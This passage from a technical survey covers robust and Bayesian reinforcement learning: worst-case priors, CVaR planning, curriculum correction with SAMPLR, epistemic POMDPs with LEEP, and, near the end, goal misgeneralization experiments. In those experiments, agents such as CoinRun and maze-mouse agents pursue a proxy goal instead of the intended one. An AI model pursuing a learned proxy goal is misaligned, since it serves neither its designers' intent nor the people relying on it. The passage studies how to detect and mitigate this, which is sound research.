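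Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a worst-case prior exists, for both return and regret, if there are finitely many MDPs with finite state and action sets, a known reward function and a finite horizon. A standard extension of the minimax theorem covers a table of continuous-valued transition probabilities if the prior is unrestricted, because each plan's return is a polynomial in $\theta$ and therefore continuous.

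They leave the question open for priors that must be products of Dirichlet distributions. This case is harder because nature can no longer average two priors freely, since a mixture of Dirichlet distributions is usually not a Dirichlet distribution. Even the two-pull problem has no worst Beta prior. As counts in a ratio of 11 to 18 shrink towards zero, nearly all the probability moves towards 0 and 1, and nature gets closer to the maximum of 0.34. But every Beta distribution leaves some probability in between, so none reaches that maximum.

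The result is different if regret is measured against a planner who knows only the prior, as in Kwon and colleagues' work on latent MDPs. If the agent knows nature's prior before choosing a policy, it can match that planner, and the shortfall is zero. If the agent has to commit first, nature can put all its weight on one level, and the shortfall becomes ordinary regret. For the two doors without a signal, the shortfall is 0 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so no single prior achieves both. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such a gap appears whenever two of the MDPs share no optimal policy.

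For a finite set of MDPs, their search for the worst prior is an alternative to the linear programs for multi-environment POMDPs. It repeatedly solves the problem for a prior near the centre of the remaining candidates, then discards those that can't be worse. In the two-door example, it could start at $b=0.5$, where the best policy is to open the left door and the expected regret is $4(1-b)=2$. The same policy has lower regret at any larger $b$, so the worst prior must be smaller. At $b=0.25$, leaving is a best policy, and its regret of $1+6b$ rises with $b$, so the worst prior must be larger. At $b=0.375$, opening the left door is best again, which leaves the interval from 0.25 to 0.375, containing the answer of 0.3. With more MDPs, each step removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability.

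A second algorithm alternates small improvements to the policy with small changes to the prior that raise regret. It is guaranteed to converge when there are finitely many MDPs and the policy has a particular form, but there is no such guarantee for Dirichlet priors.

Three sets of experiments show what these priors look like and how well the policies do:

- In bandits with two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior for each arm was about Beta(0.8, 0.8), slightly more spread out than uniform. With more arms or a higher discount factor, the counts grew and the priors became more concentrated. That is plausible, because an arm that either always or never pays reveals itself after one pull, and a patient agent loses little by checking.
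- In five randomly generated sets of 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. An exact minimax policy can't lose this comparison, so the result mostly shows that the search worked and that the uniform prior was costly.
- The last experiment allowed any MDP with five states and two actions, over 1,000 steps. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust across six test distributions, which included a uniform prior, nearly deterministic MDPs and one standard benchmark. No theorem guarantees this result, so it is better evidence that the method is useful in practice, though only on small problems.

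### Caution with a prior

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) keeps the designer's prior but changes the objective from the average return to the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha=0.2$, only the worst fifth counts, and with $\alpha=1$ the objective is the ordinary average.

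They prove that a policy's CVaR equals its expected return against an adversary with a limited budget. The adversary can raise the probability of bad values of $\theta$ and, once $\theta$ is fixed, of bad transitions. Together, these changes can multiply the joint probability of any $\theta$ and complete history by at most $1/\alpha$.

At the two doors with even odds and $\alpha=0.8$, the adversary can lower the probability of a left-hand prize from 0.5 to 0.375. Opening the left door is then worth 3.75, still more than the 3 for leaving. With $\alpha=0.5$ the adversary can lower that probability to zero, and the agent leaves, as it would under maximin. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR becomes stricter than maximin. For example, an arm known to pay nine times in ten is worth 0.9 under maximin, because its only level has $\theta=0.9$, but it is worth zero under CVaR with a small enough $\alpha$,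 because a pull can pay nothing.

In the two-pull problem, a little caution is enough to change the decision. Under the uniform prior, trying the unknown arm yields 0.55 half the time, 1 a sixth of the time and 2 a third of the time. On average, this is only slightly better than a guaranteed 1.10, and the advantage disappears once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.99.

Rigter and colleagues' planner, RA-BAMCP, searches a game tree in which the agent and the adversary take turns, with the adversary's remaining budget as part of the state. In their first test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to six times. Its prior for the chance of winning a bet is Beta(10/11, 1/11), with a mean of about 0.91. With $\alpha=0.03$, RA-BAMCP kept almost all of its 10 units, as did a much slower method. A planner that replaced the prior with its mean averaged zero in its worst 3% of episodes.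 The spread of the prior again changes how the agent should act, because it affects the chance of losing six bets in a row. That chance is about one in 1.8 million using only the mean, but nearly 2% under the actual prior, because a first loss makes it more likely that the odds are bad.

In the second test a car has to cross a city with four types of road and unknown travel times. Reaching the destination earns 80, minus the time taken:

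| Method | Average of the worst 3% | Average of the worst 20% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP, $\alpha=0.03$ | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Policy gradient, $\alpha=0.03$ | 23.9 | 25.4 | 29.0 |
| RA-BAMCP, $\alpha=0.2$ | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Policy gradient, $\alpha=0.2$ | 10.1 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
| BAMCP, average return | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

RA-BAMCP was clearly best for the worst fifth of episodes. For the worst 3%, a policy trained in advance by gradient methods did slightly better, although its training took about ten hours. In both cases, the most cautious agents had an average return about 40% lower than BAMCP's.

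*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR at every step to the posterior over transition probabilities, instead of once to the total return. This penalizes uncertainty about the probabilities but not the randomness of the transitions themselves, and the penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ observations.

Rigter and colleagues drew the true MDP for every test episode from the agent's own prior, so their results only measure how well the planner avoids bad outcomes when the prior is right. The adversary can't correct every mistake in the prior, because it only multiplies probabilities. If the milk's owner gives the warmer fridge setting a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero for every $\alpha$.

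## Curricula and finite training sets: priors that come from training

The priors so far came from a designer, data or an adversary. Training can also supply a prior, even if nobody chose it as one. An agent trained to maximize its average return on levels drawn from a distribution $\mu$ is being trained to maximize $\bar U_\mu(\pi)$, its policy's return in the reduced POMDP with prior $\mu$. It learns to act as if levels occur as often as they did in training, whether or not that is true of the levels it meets later.

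### Learning odds without calculating them

In the two-pull problem, suppose that every training episode draws the unknown arm's chance of paying uniformly between 0 and 1. In two-thirds of the episodes where the arm pays on the first pull, it pays again on the second. An agent that only learns which second pull earns more after a success will therefore stay with the unknown arm, which is the Bayes-optimal choice. If training draws the chance from Beta(10,10) instead, the agent learns to return to the known arm. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes this as an implicit filter. Among training episodes that share a history, each level appears in proportion to its posterior probability.

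*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) checked this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits with known optimal solutions. After training, recurrent networks performed almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, though the tasks were small, with episodes of 20 steps. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for the result to hold more generally: the network must be able to represent the optimal solution, and training must find it.

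Training by imitation can give a different policy for the same $\mu$. According to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a network that learns to copy the best action for each training task behaves as if it drew one task from its posterior and took that task to be the real one. At the two doors with $b=0.28$, such an agent would open the left door 28% of the time and the right door otherwise, for an average of 2.86. It would never leave, although leaving is worth 3, because leaving is never the best action when the prize's location is known.

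The training distribution also doesn't determine what an agent does after a history that never occurs in training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the hypothesis that a network identifies similar training tasks and acts as if it faced one of them. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points to evidence that this can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment, agents kept improving on bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training. A strict Bayesian could do that only if its prior gave such bandits some probability, however small.

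### When a curriculum changes the odds

Domain randomization keeps $\mu$ fixed throughout training, whereas an adaptive curriculum, such as one that seeks high regret, keeps changing it. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) compares the curriculum's distribution $P$ with the true distribution $\overline P$, which the agent will face after training, and calls the mismatch *curriculum-induced covariate shift*.

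Much of this shift does no harm, because the odds stop mattering once the agent's history $\tau$ reveals $\theta$. The shift matters for *aleatoric* parameters, which remain uncertain given what the agent has seen. Under the true distribution, the expected return of a policy after $\tau$ is

$$\overline V(\pi\mid\tau)\;\propto\;\sum_\theta\overline P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta).$$

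The curriculum replaces $\overline P(\theta)$ with $P(\theta)$ and leaves the other two factors unchanged. Jiang and colleagues call this shift problematic if it changes the best policy after some history. They assume that every level with positive probability under $\overline P$ also has positive probability in training.

Their main example is a self-driving car that can't see black ice in advance. Ice is rare but difficult to drive on, so a curriculum might concentrate on it. The car may then learn to expect ice everywhere and drive very slowly in fine weather.

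One remedy is *naive grounding*, in which the curriculum controls everything except the aleatoric parameters, which the algorithm draws from $\overline P$. Those parameters then have the right probabilities during training, but the car gets little practice on ice.

### SAMPLR

Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) lets the curriculum choose the ice too, and corrects what the agent learns from it. It builds on prioritized level replay (PLR). On each level that PLR has stored for training, every step works as follows:

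1. The algorithm takes the history so far and uses Bayes' rule, with $\overline P$ as the prior, to calculate a posterior over the aleatoric parameters.
2. It draws values from this posterior and puts them into a second simulator, with the agent in the same physical state as in the real level.
3. The second simulator carries out the agent's action and returns a reward and a next state.
4. The learning update uses this *fictitious transition* in place of the real one. So does the estimate of the level's regret.
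5. The real level continues, and the second simulator resets to match it.

The curriculum still determines which histories the agent practises on, but the outcomes after each history now occur with their true probabilities. In the driving experiment, the prior for the share of icy tiles is Beta(1,15), with a mean of about 6%. If three of the first ten tiles were icy, the posterior is Beta(4,22), and the second simulator puts ice on about 15% of the remaining tiles on average, even if half the tiles on the curriculum's track are icy.

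SAMPLR needs a simulator that can reset to any state, as well as the distribution $\overline P$ over the aleatoric parameters. Jiang and colleagues argue that this distribution is often available from data or from the rules, as in games of chance, and suggest estimating it from samples when it isn't. Either way, someone has to specify part of what the UPOMDP leaves open. In the driving experiment, they correct the probability of ice but not the distribution of track shapes, although a driver who sees only the nearby track is also uncertain about the next bends.

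### Apples, bananas and ice

In the first experiment, the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking locked doors open, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent isn't told which. It earns 3 for eating the apple when the apple is correct, 10 for eating the banana when the banana is correct, and nothing for a wrong choice. The apple is correct with probability 0.7, so always eating the apple earns 2.1 on average and always eating the banana earns 3.

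The apple becomes the better choice only if its probability exceeds $10/13$, or about 0.77. At equilibrium, a regret-seeking curriculum would raise the probability to this value, where the two fruits tie. The minimax-regret policy would then eat the apple 3 times in 13 and earn 2.79 under the true odds. In practice, the share of apple levels under PLR kept swinging back and forth, and the better choice of fruit kept changing.

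After 200 million training steps, PLR had the lowest return. Domain randomization trained with the correct fruit probabilities but rarely learned to get through the rooms, and its return levelled off at about 1. PLR with naive grounding solved levels with more rooms and always chose the banana when it solved one. Its advantage shrank when Jiang and colleagues lowered the apple's probability to 0.5 or 0.3, further from the tipping point. The correct fruit affects only the final reward, so SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding here and the experiment doesn't test the second simulator.

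It does help explain the paper's main theorem. If a policy's average return under the true odds is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on the histories from its highest-regret levels, then it is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on the histories from every level, including rare ones. This doesn't guarantee a good return on each level. An agent that always eats the banana gets nothing on an apple level, but its choice there counts as 3 in the theorem because that is its average return under the true odds.

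In the driving experiment, a tile with black ice has no friction, so the car can't brake or accelerate on it. After five million steps, Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than those in training. These are the average returns over ten runs, with standard errors:

| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomization | PLR | PLR, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
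|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from Beta(1,15) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 0.4 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 0.6 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 0.8 | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding under the true distribution and clearly better on very icy tracks. Such tracks are extremely rare under Beta(1,15), where the share of ice exceeds 0.4 on about one track in 2,100. PLR did badly because it trained on too little ice, when the expected problem was too much. This was probably because returns are higher on clear tracks and regret grows with returns. A designer therefore can't assume that a regret-based curriculum will make an agent too cautious. The second simulator used exact physics and an exact posterior, so the table shows how well the correction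 can work with perfect information.

More recent work on shifting curricula mostly has other aims. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examines whether techniques that stabilize optimization help an agent keep adapting as the levels change. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) raises the upper limits of parameters that make the task harder, with an optional penalty for abrupt changes between successive distributions, though a series of small changes can still lead far from the true distribution. PATH, the method in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, replays levels in proportion to estimated regret. The goal is for the agent to master all of them, so PATH has no true distribution to return to.

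### Only 200 levels

Even if the training levels come from the true distribution, there may be too few of them. With $N$ levels, training uses a prior that gives each of them probability $1/N$ and every other level zero.

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes from Maze, a game in the Procgen benchmark, which generates levels automatically. They hid the walls and the goal. Such an agent can work out which maze it is in from the moves that succeed and then follow a memorized route, which is sensible under a prior containing only those 128 mazes. The trained agent solved 85% of them but did about as well as a random policy on new ones.

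*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that a limited training set leaves the agent uncertain even when nothing is hidden. In its example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. With enough practice, the robot reads every training map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in every training zoo. In a new zoo, following the map is best only if the robot reads unfamiliar maps correctly more than 95% of the time, so a robot that reads them correctly 80% of the time would do better to peek.

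The task is fully observed, because the map determines where the otters are. The robot just doesn't know the rule that connects maps to enclosures. The *epistemic POMDP* makes this rule part of the hidden state. Let $M$ be a complete environment, including how it behaves in contexts that the agent has never seen, and let $D$ be the evidence from training. A prior $\mathcal P(M)$ and Bayes' rule give a posterior $\mathcal P(M\mid D)$. At the start of each episode, nature draws an environment from this posterior and a starting state from that environment:

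$$\rho^{\text{po}}(M,s_0)=\mathcal P(M\mid D)\,\rho_M(s_0).$$

This is the reduced POMDP with $\theta=M$ and the posterior as its prior, and the agent sees $s$ but not $M$. Each $M$ covers all possible zoos, so it isn't a single level in the usual sense. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP, provided the true environment is drawn from the prior $\mathcal P(M)$. The proof takes a few lines because both returns are averages over the same posterior.

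### Guessing again after a mistake

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with FashionMNIST, a set of images of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees an image and guesses its category until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and at most 20 guesses. They trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on 10,000 images. It learned to give one answer per image and repeat it, which is harmless when the answer is right. When it misjudged a new image, it repeated the wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. Two alternatives with the same training performance did better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely.

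To see how much this matters, suppose the posterior gives two categories probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36:

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the likelier category | 7.2 |
| Guess at random between the two | 1.0 |
| Guess with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7 | 0.96 |
| Try the likelier category, then the other | 0.36 |

The third row shows the best policy without memory, which guesses each category with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. The last row shows the best policy overall. An agent that knew the rule would have no use for a process of elimination.

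A policy can be optimal in nearly every environment the agent considers possible and still do badly. In a slightly simplified version of one of the paper's proofs, the action "switch" has a 0.99 probability of earning 1 at every step and a 0.01 probability of losing 199 at every step, while "stay" earns nothing. Always switching is optimal in 99% of cases, but its expected reward is −1 per step, compared with −0.5 for choosing between the two actions at random.

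Making the agent more random in general, as many training methods do, is not enough either, because the agent should randomize only where it is uncertain. In another proof, the agent descends a tree by turning left or right at each level. The goal is either at the far left or at the far right, with equal probability, and a failed attempt returns the agent to the top. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at the top and then keeps turning the same way, so each attempt succeeds half the time. With ten levels, an agent that also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each lower level succeeds in 19% of attempts.

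### LEEP

An exact posterior over environments is out of reach for games with image observations. LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) approximates it with a few policies:

1. Draw four sets of levels from the 200 training levels, with replacement. Each set stands in for one environment drawn from the posterior.
2. Train a separate policy on each set.
3. Combine the policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
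4. During training, penalize each policy for differing from the combination.
5. Use the combination at test time.

If three policies give "left" probability 1 and one gives "right" probability 1, the combination chooses each half the time. An average would choose "left" 75% of the time, and the square-root rule from the guessing game would choose it 63%. LEEP therefore hedges more than the posterior alone justifies, but in Maze it did better than a version that used the average.

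The paper proves that a similar objective gives the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments. The theorem requires a penalty weight proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. LEEP uses a weight of 1, chosen by a search on Maze, and a slightly different penalty, so experiments are needed to show whether it works.

Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four Procgen games. On new levels, LEEP clearly outperformed PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and did about as well in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO became worse than a random policy as training went on, but LEEP didn't. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

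Zisselman and colleagues later tested LEEP on all 16 games, alongside their own method, ExpGen. These are some of the scores on new levels, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

LEEP beat PPO only in the first three. In Miner and StarPilot it scored poorly even on the training levels (1.9 against 11.3 in Miner), so its low scores there aren't failures to generalize. LEEP divides its training steps among four policies, so each trains for far fewer steps than a single PPO agent.

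ExpGen also uses an ensemble but changes what the agent does when the members disagree. It trains ten policies to earn rewards and an eleventh to visit as many different states as possible. If enough of the ten agree, the agent follows them, and otherwise it explores for a few steps. Exploring carries over well to new levels. In Maze, the exploring policy scored only 1.7% lower on new levels than in training, compared with 38.8% lower for a policy trained on rewards. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring at test time could be dangerous where one wrong action leads to disaster.

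### A true distribution or a prior over environments

SAMPLR deals with uncertainty that remains however many levels the agent trains on, while the epistemic POMDP deals with uncertainty that training on more levels would remove. If zoos had no maps and the otters lived on the north side in 70% of them, more training would improve the robot's estimate of the 70% but wouldn't reveal where the otters are in a new zoo. If zoos did have maps, training in more zoos would teach the robot to read them, so it could find the otters in a new one.

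SAMPLR and the epistemic POMDP also need different distributions. SAMPLR needs $\overline P$, which describes how often conditions such as icy roads occur, so records of those conditions can help to estimate it. The epistemic POMDP needs $\mathcal P(M)$, a prior over complete environments, only one of which is real. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) similarly distinguishes problems in which the task varies from those in which the agent is unsure about a single task.

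LEEP's prior is implicit. The four sets of levels differ only in which training levels they contain and how often, and the networks determine what the policies do on a new level, so the effective prior depends partly on the network's design. LEEP also wouldn't correct a biased curriculum, because sets drawn from levels with too much ice would have too much ice as well. SAMPLR wouldn't stop an agent from memorizing 200 tracks.

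Matching the true distribution may not be the best aim when data are limited. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that heavier-tailed training distributions, which produce extreme tasks more often, help a model recognize the right task, especially when conditions change. But they also make the model generalize worse when training data are limited.

*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP beyond games, to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. The agent is uncertain about states and actions that the data barely cover. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) give a different argument for ensembles in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They train new policies to copy an already trained one and prove, under certain assumptions,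 a bound on how well the copies generalize. The bound suggests using several copies and as much varied data from the training levels as possible.

Other researchers try to reduce the uncertainty instead of planning around it. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) uses a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the state, and reports significant gains on Procgen tasks. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better representations can't solve the whole problem, and tests by Zisselman and colleagues suggest that how much they help depends on the game. IDAAC, a method that trains the agent to ignore irrelevant features, scored 18.5 in BigFish, three times ExpGen's score. In Maze, where the layout changes from level to level, it scored 5.6, no better than PPO. ExpGen with IDAAC as its learning algorithm scored 18.5 in BigFish and 7.8 in Maze.

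## Goal misgeneralization: when the revealing levels are rare

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal*, which led to much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. For example, the agent might find its way through a new maze well but go to the wrong place. This is harder to notice than the failure of an agent that has only memorized its training mazes and gets lost in a new one.

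*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin".

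The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralization from *goal misspecification*, in which developers give a system a goal that poorly represents what they want. In CoinRun, the training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, in which coins spread over the last fifth of each training level were enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

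The coin's position is one of the free parameters in $\theta$, so the prior $\mu$ determines the share of training levels with the coin elsewhere.

### Levels where the two goals differ

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the share of revealing levels is very small. Its main example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is.

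They assume at first that the agent sees the whole level. They also keep the reward function separate from the environment, so that they can score the same policy under both goals. Let $U_\theta(\pi)$ be its expected return on level $\theta$ under the true goal, with best value $V^\star_\theta$, and let $\tilde U_\theta(\pi)$ be its expected return under the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

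$$\arg\max_\pi\tilde U_\theta(\pi)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_\pi U_\theta(\pi).$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of $V^\star_\theta$ by more than $C$. These are the revealing levels, because they are the only ones where an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than $C$ in expected return.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are revealing. But a maze where walls completely cut off the cheese is never revealing, because every policy earns zero reward.

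Each training level is revealing with probability $\alpha$ and non-distinguishing otherwise. After training, the probability of a revealing level rises to $\beta$. The danger of goal misgeneralization is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

### What a rare level is worth

Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ pursues the proxy on every level. It loses $\Delta$ on each revealing level and nothing on the others. Because the agent sees $\theta$, a single policy can achieve $V^\star_\theta$ on every level, as shown earlier for contextual MDPs. The proxy policy's expected shortfall under $\mu$ is therefore

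$$\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\big[V^\star_\theta-U_\theta(\tilde\pi)\big]=\alpha\Delta.$$

In the mouse's maze, $\Delta$ is close to 1. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and with a discount factor of 0.999, cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets none of this.

With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\Delta=1$, the proxy policy is within 0.001 of optimal, yet its worst-case regret is still 1:

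| Share of revealing levels, $\alpha$ | Expected shortfall | Worst-case regret | Revealing levels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 156,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 15,600 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,560 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 | 16 |

The last column assumes 200 million training steps, the usual length in the experiments described below, with a new level every 128 steps.

An exact optimizer would not return the proxy policy for any positive $\alpha$, but real training stops short of the optimum. If it stops within 0.001 of the optimum, it could still return the proxy policy under the prior in the example. Under a prior with $\alpha=0.5$, the same policy would fall short by 0.5, so training to the same tolerance would exclude it.

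How much this matters depends on how often the agent meets revealing levels after training. If they stay as rare as they were in training, the proxy policy will keep losing only 0.001 per level on average, which a designer might accept. If every new level is revealing, it will lose a thousand times as much.

### The two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this arithmetic as a theorem about maximizing expected return. They assume that all returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return. They prove (Theorem 1) that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy after training and falls more than $\beta C$ short under the true goal.

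The proof constructs such a policy. On each revealing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than $C$. On every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which loses nothing. In training it can lose at most 1 on a fraction $\alpha$ of levels, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. After training it loses more than $C$ on a fraction $\beta$ of levels. The condition $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ allows for losses as large as 1. If the losses average $\Delta$, then $\alpha\Delta\le\varepsilon$ is enough. The theorem shows only that training could end with this policy.

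By Theorem 2, on minimax regret, if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, then its expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution over $\Theta$. This holds because an agent that sees the level can have zero regret on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and so is its average regret over any distribution.

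This proof doesn't use the proxy, so the designer doesn't have to guess which proxy the agent might learn, and the guarantee covers every other kind of failure on levels in $\Theta$ too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every distribution must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

The same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter requirement in the second theorem, where it limits the loss on each level, than in the first, where it limits only the average loss. The comparison is therefore less one-sided than the theorems suggest. If the average loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the average loss on revealing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$, a designer could keep that loss to at most 0.1 by maximizing expected return to within 0.0001. The theorems don't show whether a neural network can more easily meet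 this tighter limit on the average loss or the limit on each level.

If $\Theta$ includes a maze with unreachable cheese, maximin ranks all mice equal, so it cannot rule out one that always goes to the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained against adversaries that minimized return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversaries' stored levels for most values of $\alpha$. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

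### Mice, dishes and keys

The main experiments used three environments on a 13-by-13 grid with random walls:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner on ordinary levels and anywhere on revealing ones.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square on ordinary levels and have separate squares on revealing ones. Reaching the dish ends the episode.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all wastes time.

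Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two methods that favour levels with high estimated regret. One was a version of PLR that trains only on its stored levels, and the other was ACCEL, which also adds edited copies of those levels. In the main tests, ACCEL's edits could change details such as the walls but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

Each method used two estimates of regret in turn. The practical estimate is maximum Monte Carlo with the agent's current average return in place of its predictions. The other estimate also replaces the agent's highest return with the true best return, which a separate program calculates. For Keys and Chests, this program has to check 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests on every level.

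The share of revealing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The researchers then tested the agents on revealing levels:

| Environment | Domain randomization | Methods based on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Fails below about 10% | All succeed at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Succeed at some shares where domain randomization fails |
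| Keys and Chests | Fails below about 10% | ACCEL does worse than domain randomization with estimated regret, but well with exact regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination and performed well in all three environments at every nonzero share of revealing levels. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods.

Agents that missed the cheese on revealing levels still reached the corner or the dish, and they still did well on ordinary levels, so these failures were not a general loss of skill. The regret-based methods usually did better because they trained on revealing levels far more often than the generator produced them.

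The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run, because they play extra levels to estimate regret, but extra training time alone doesn't explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the problem with a 0.1% share of revealing levels when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million.

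The agent's input also mattered. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received six identical layers showing the dish and one showing the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. With a single layer for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares of revealing levels. The extra layers don't change $\alpha\Delta$, so it measures the training incentive to reject the proxy but not how easily a network learns it.

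Even the better agents weren't minimax-regret policies. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, they found some positions where an otherwise successful agent failed to get it.

### The corner comes first

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies the order in which an agent learns different behaviors in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner. The cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and at a uniformly random position in the rest, so most levels were revealing. The agent still began by moving up and left at random. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. The paper shares an author with the 2025 study but doesn't compare training methods.

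Their explanation is that learning trades performance against simplicity. They analyse an idealized Bayesian learner that favours policies with a low value of, roughly,

$$nG+\lambda\log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $G$ is the policy's expected regret under the training distribution, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. For the proxy policy, $G=\alpha\Delta$. If going to the cheese has zero regret but is more complex by $d$, the learner switches to it once

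$$n\alpha\Delta>d\log n.$$

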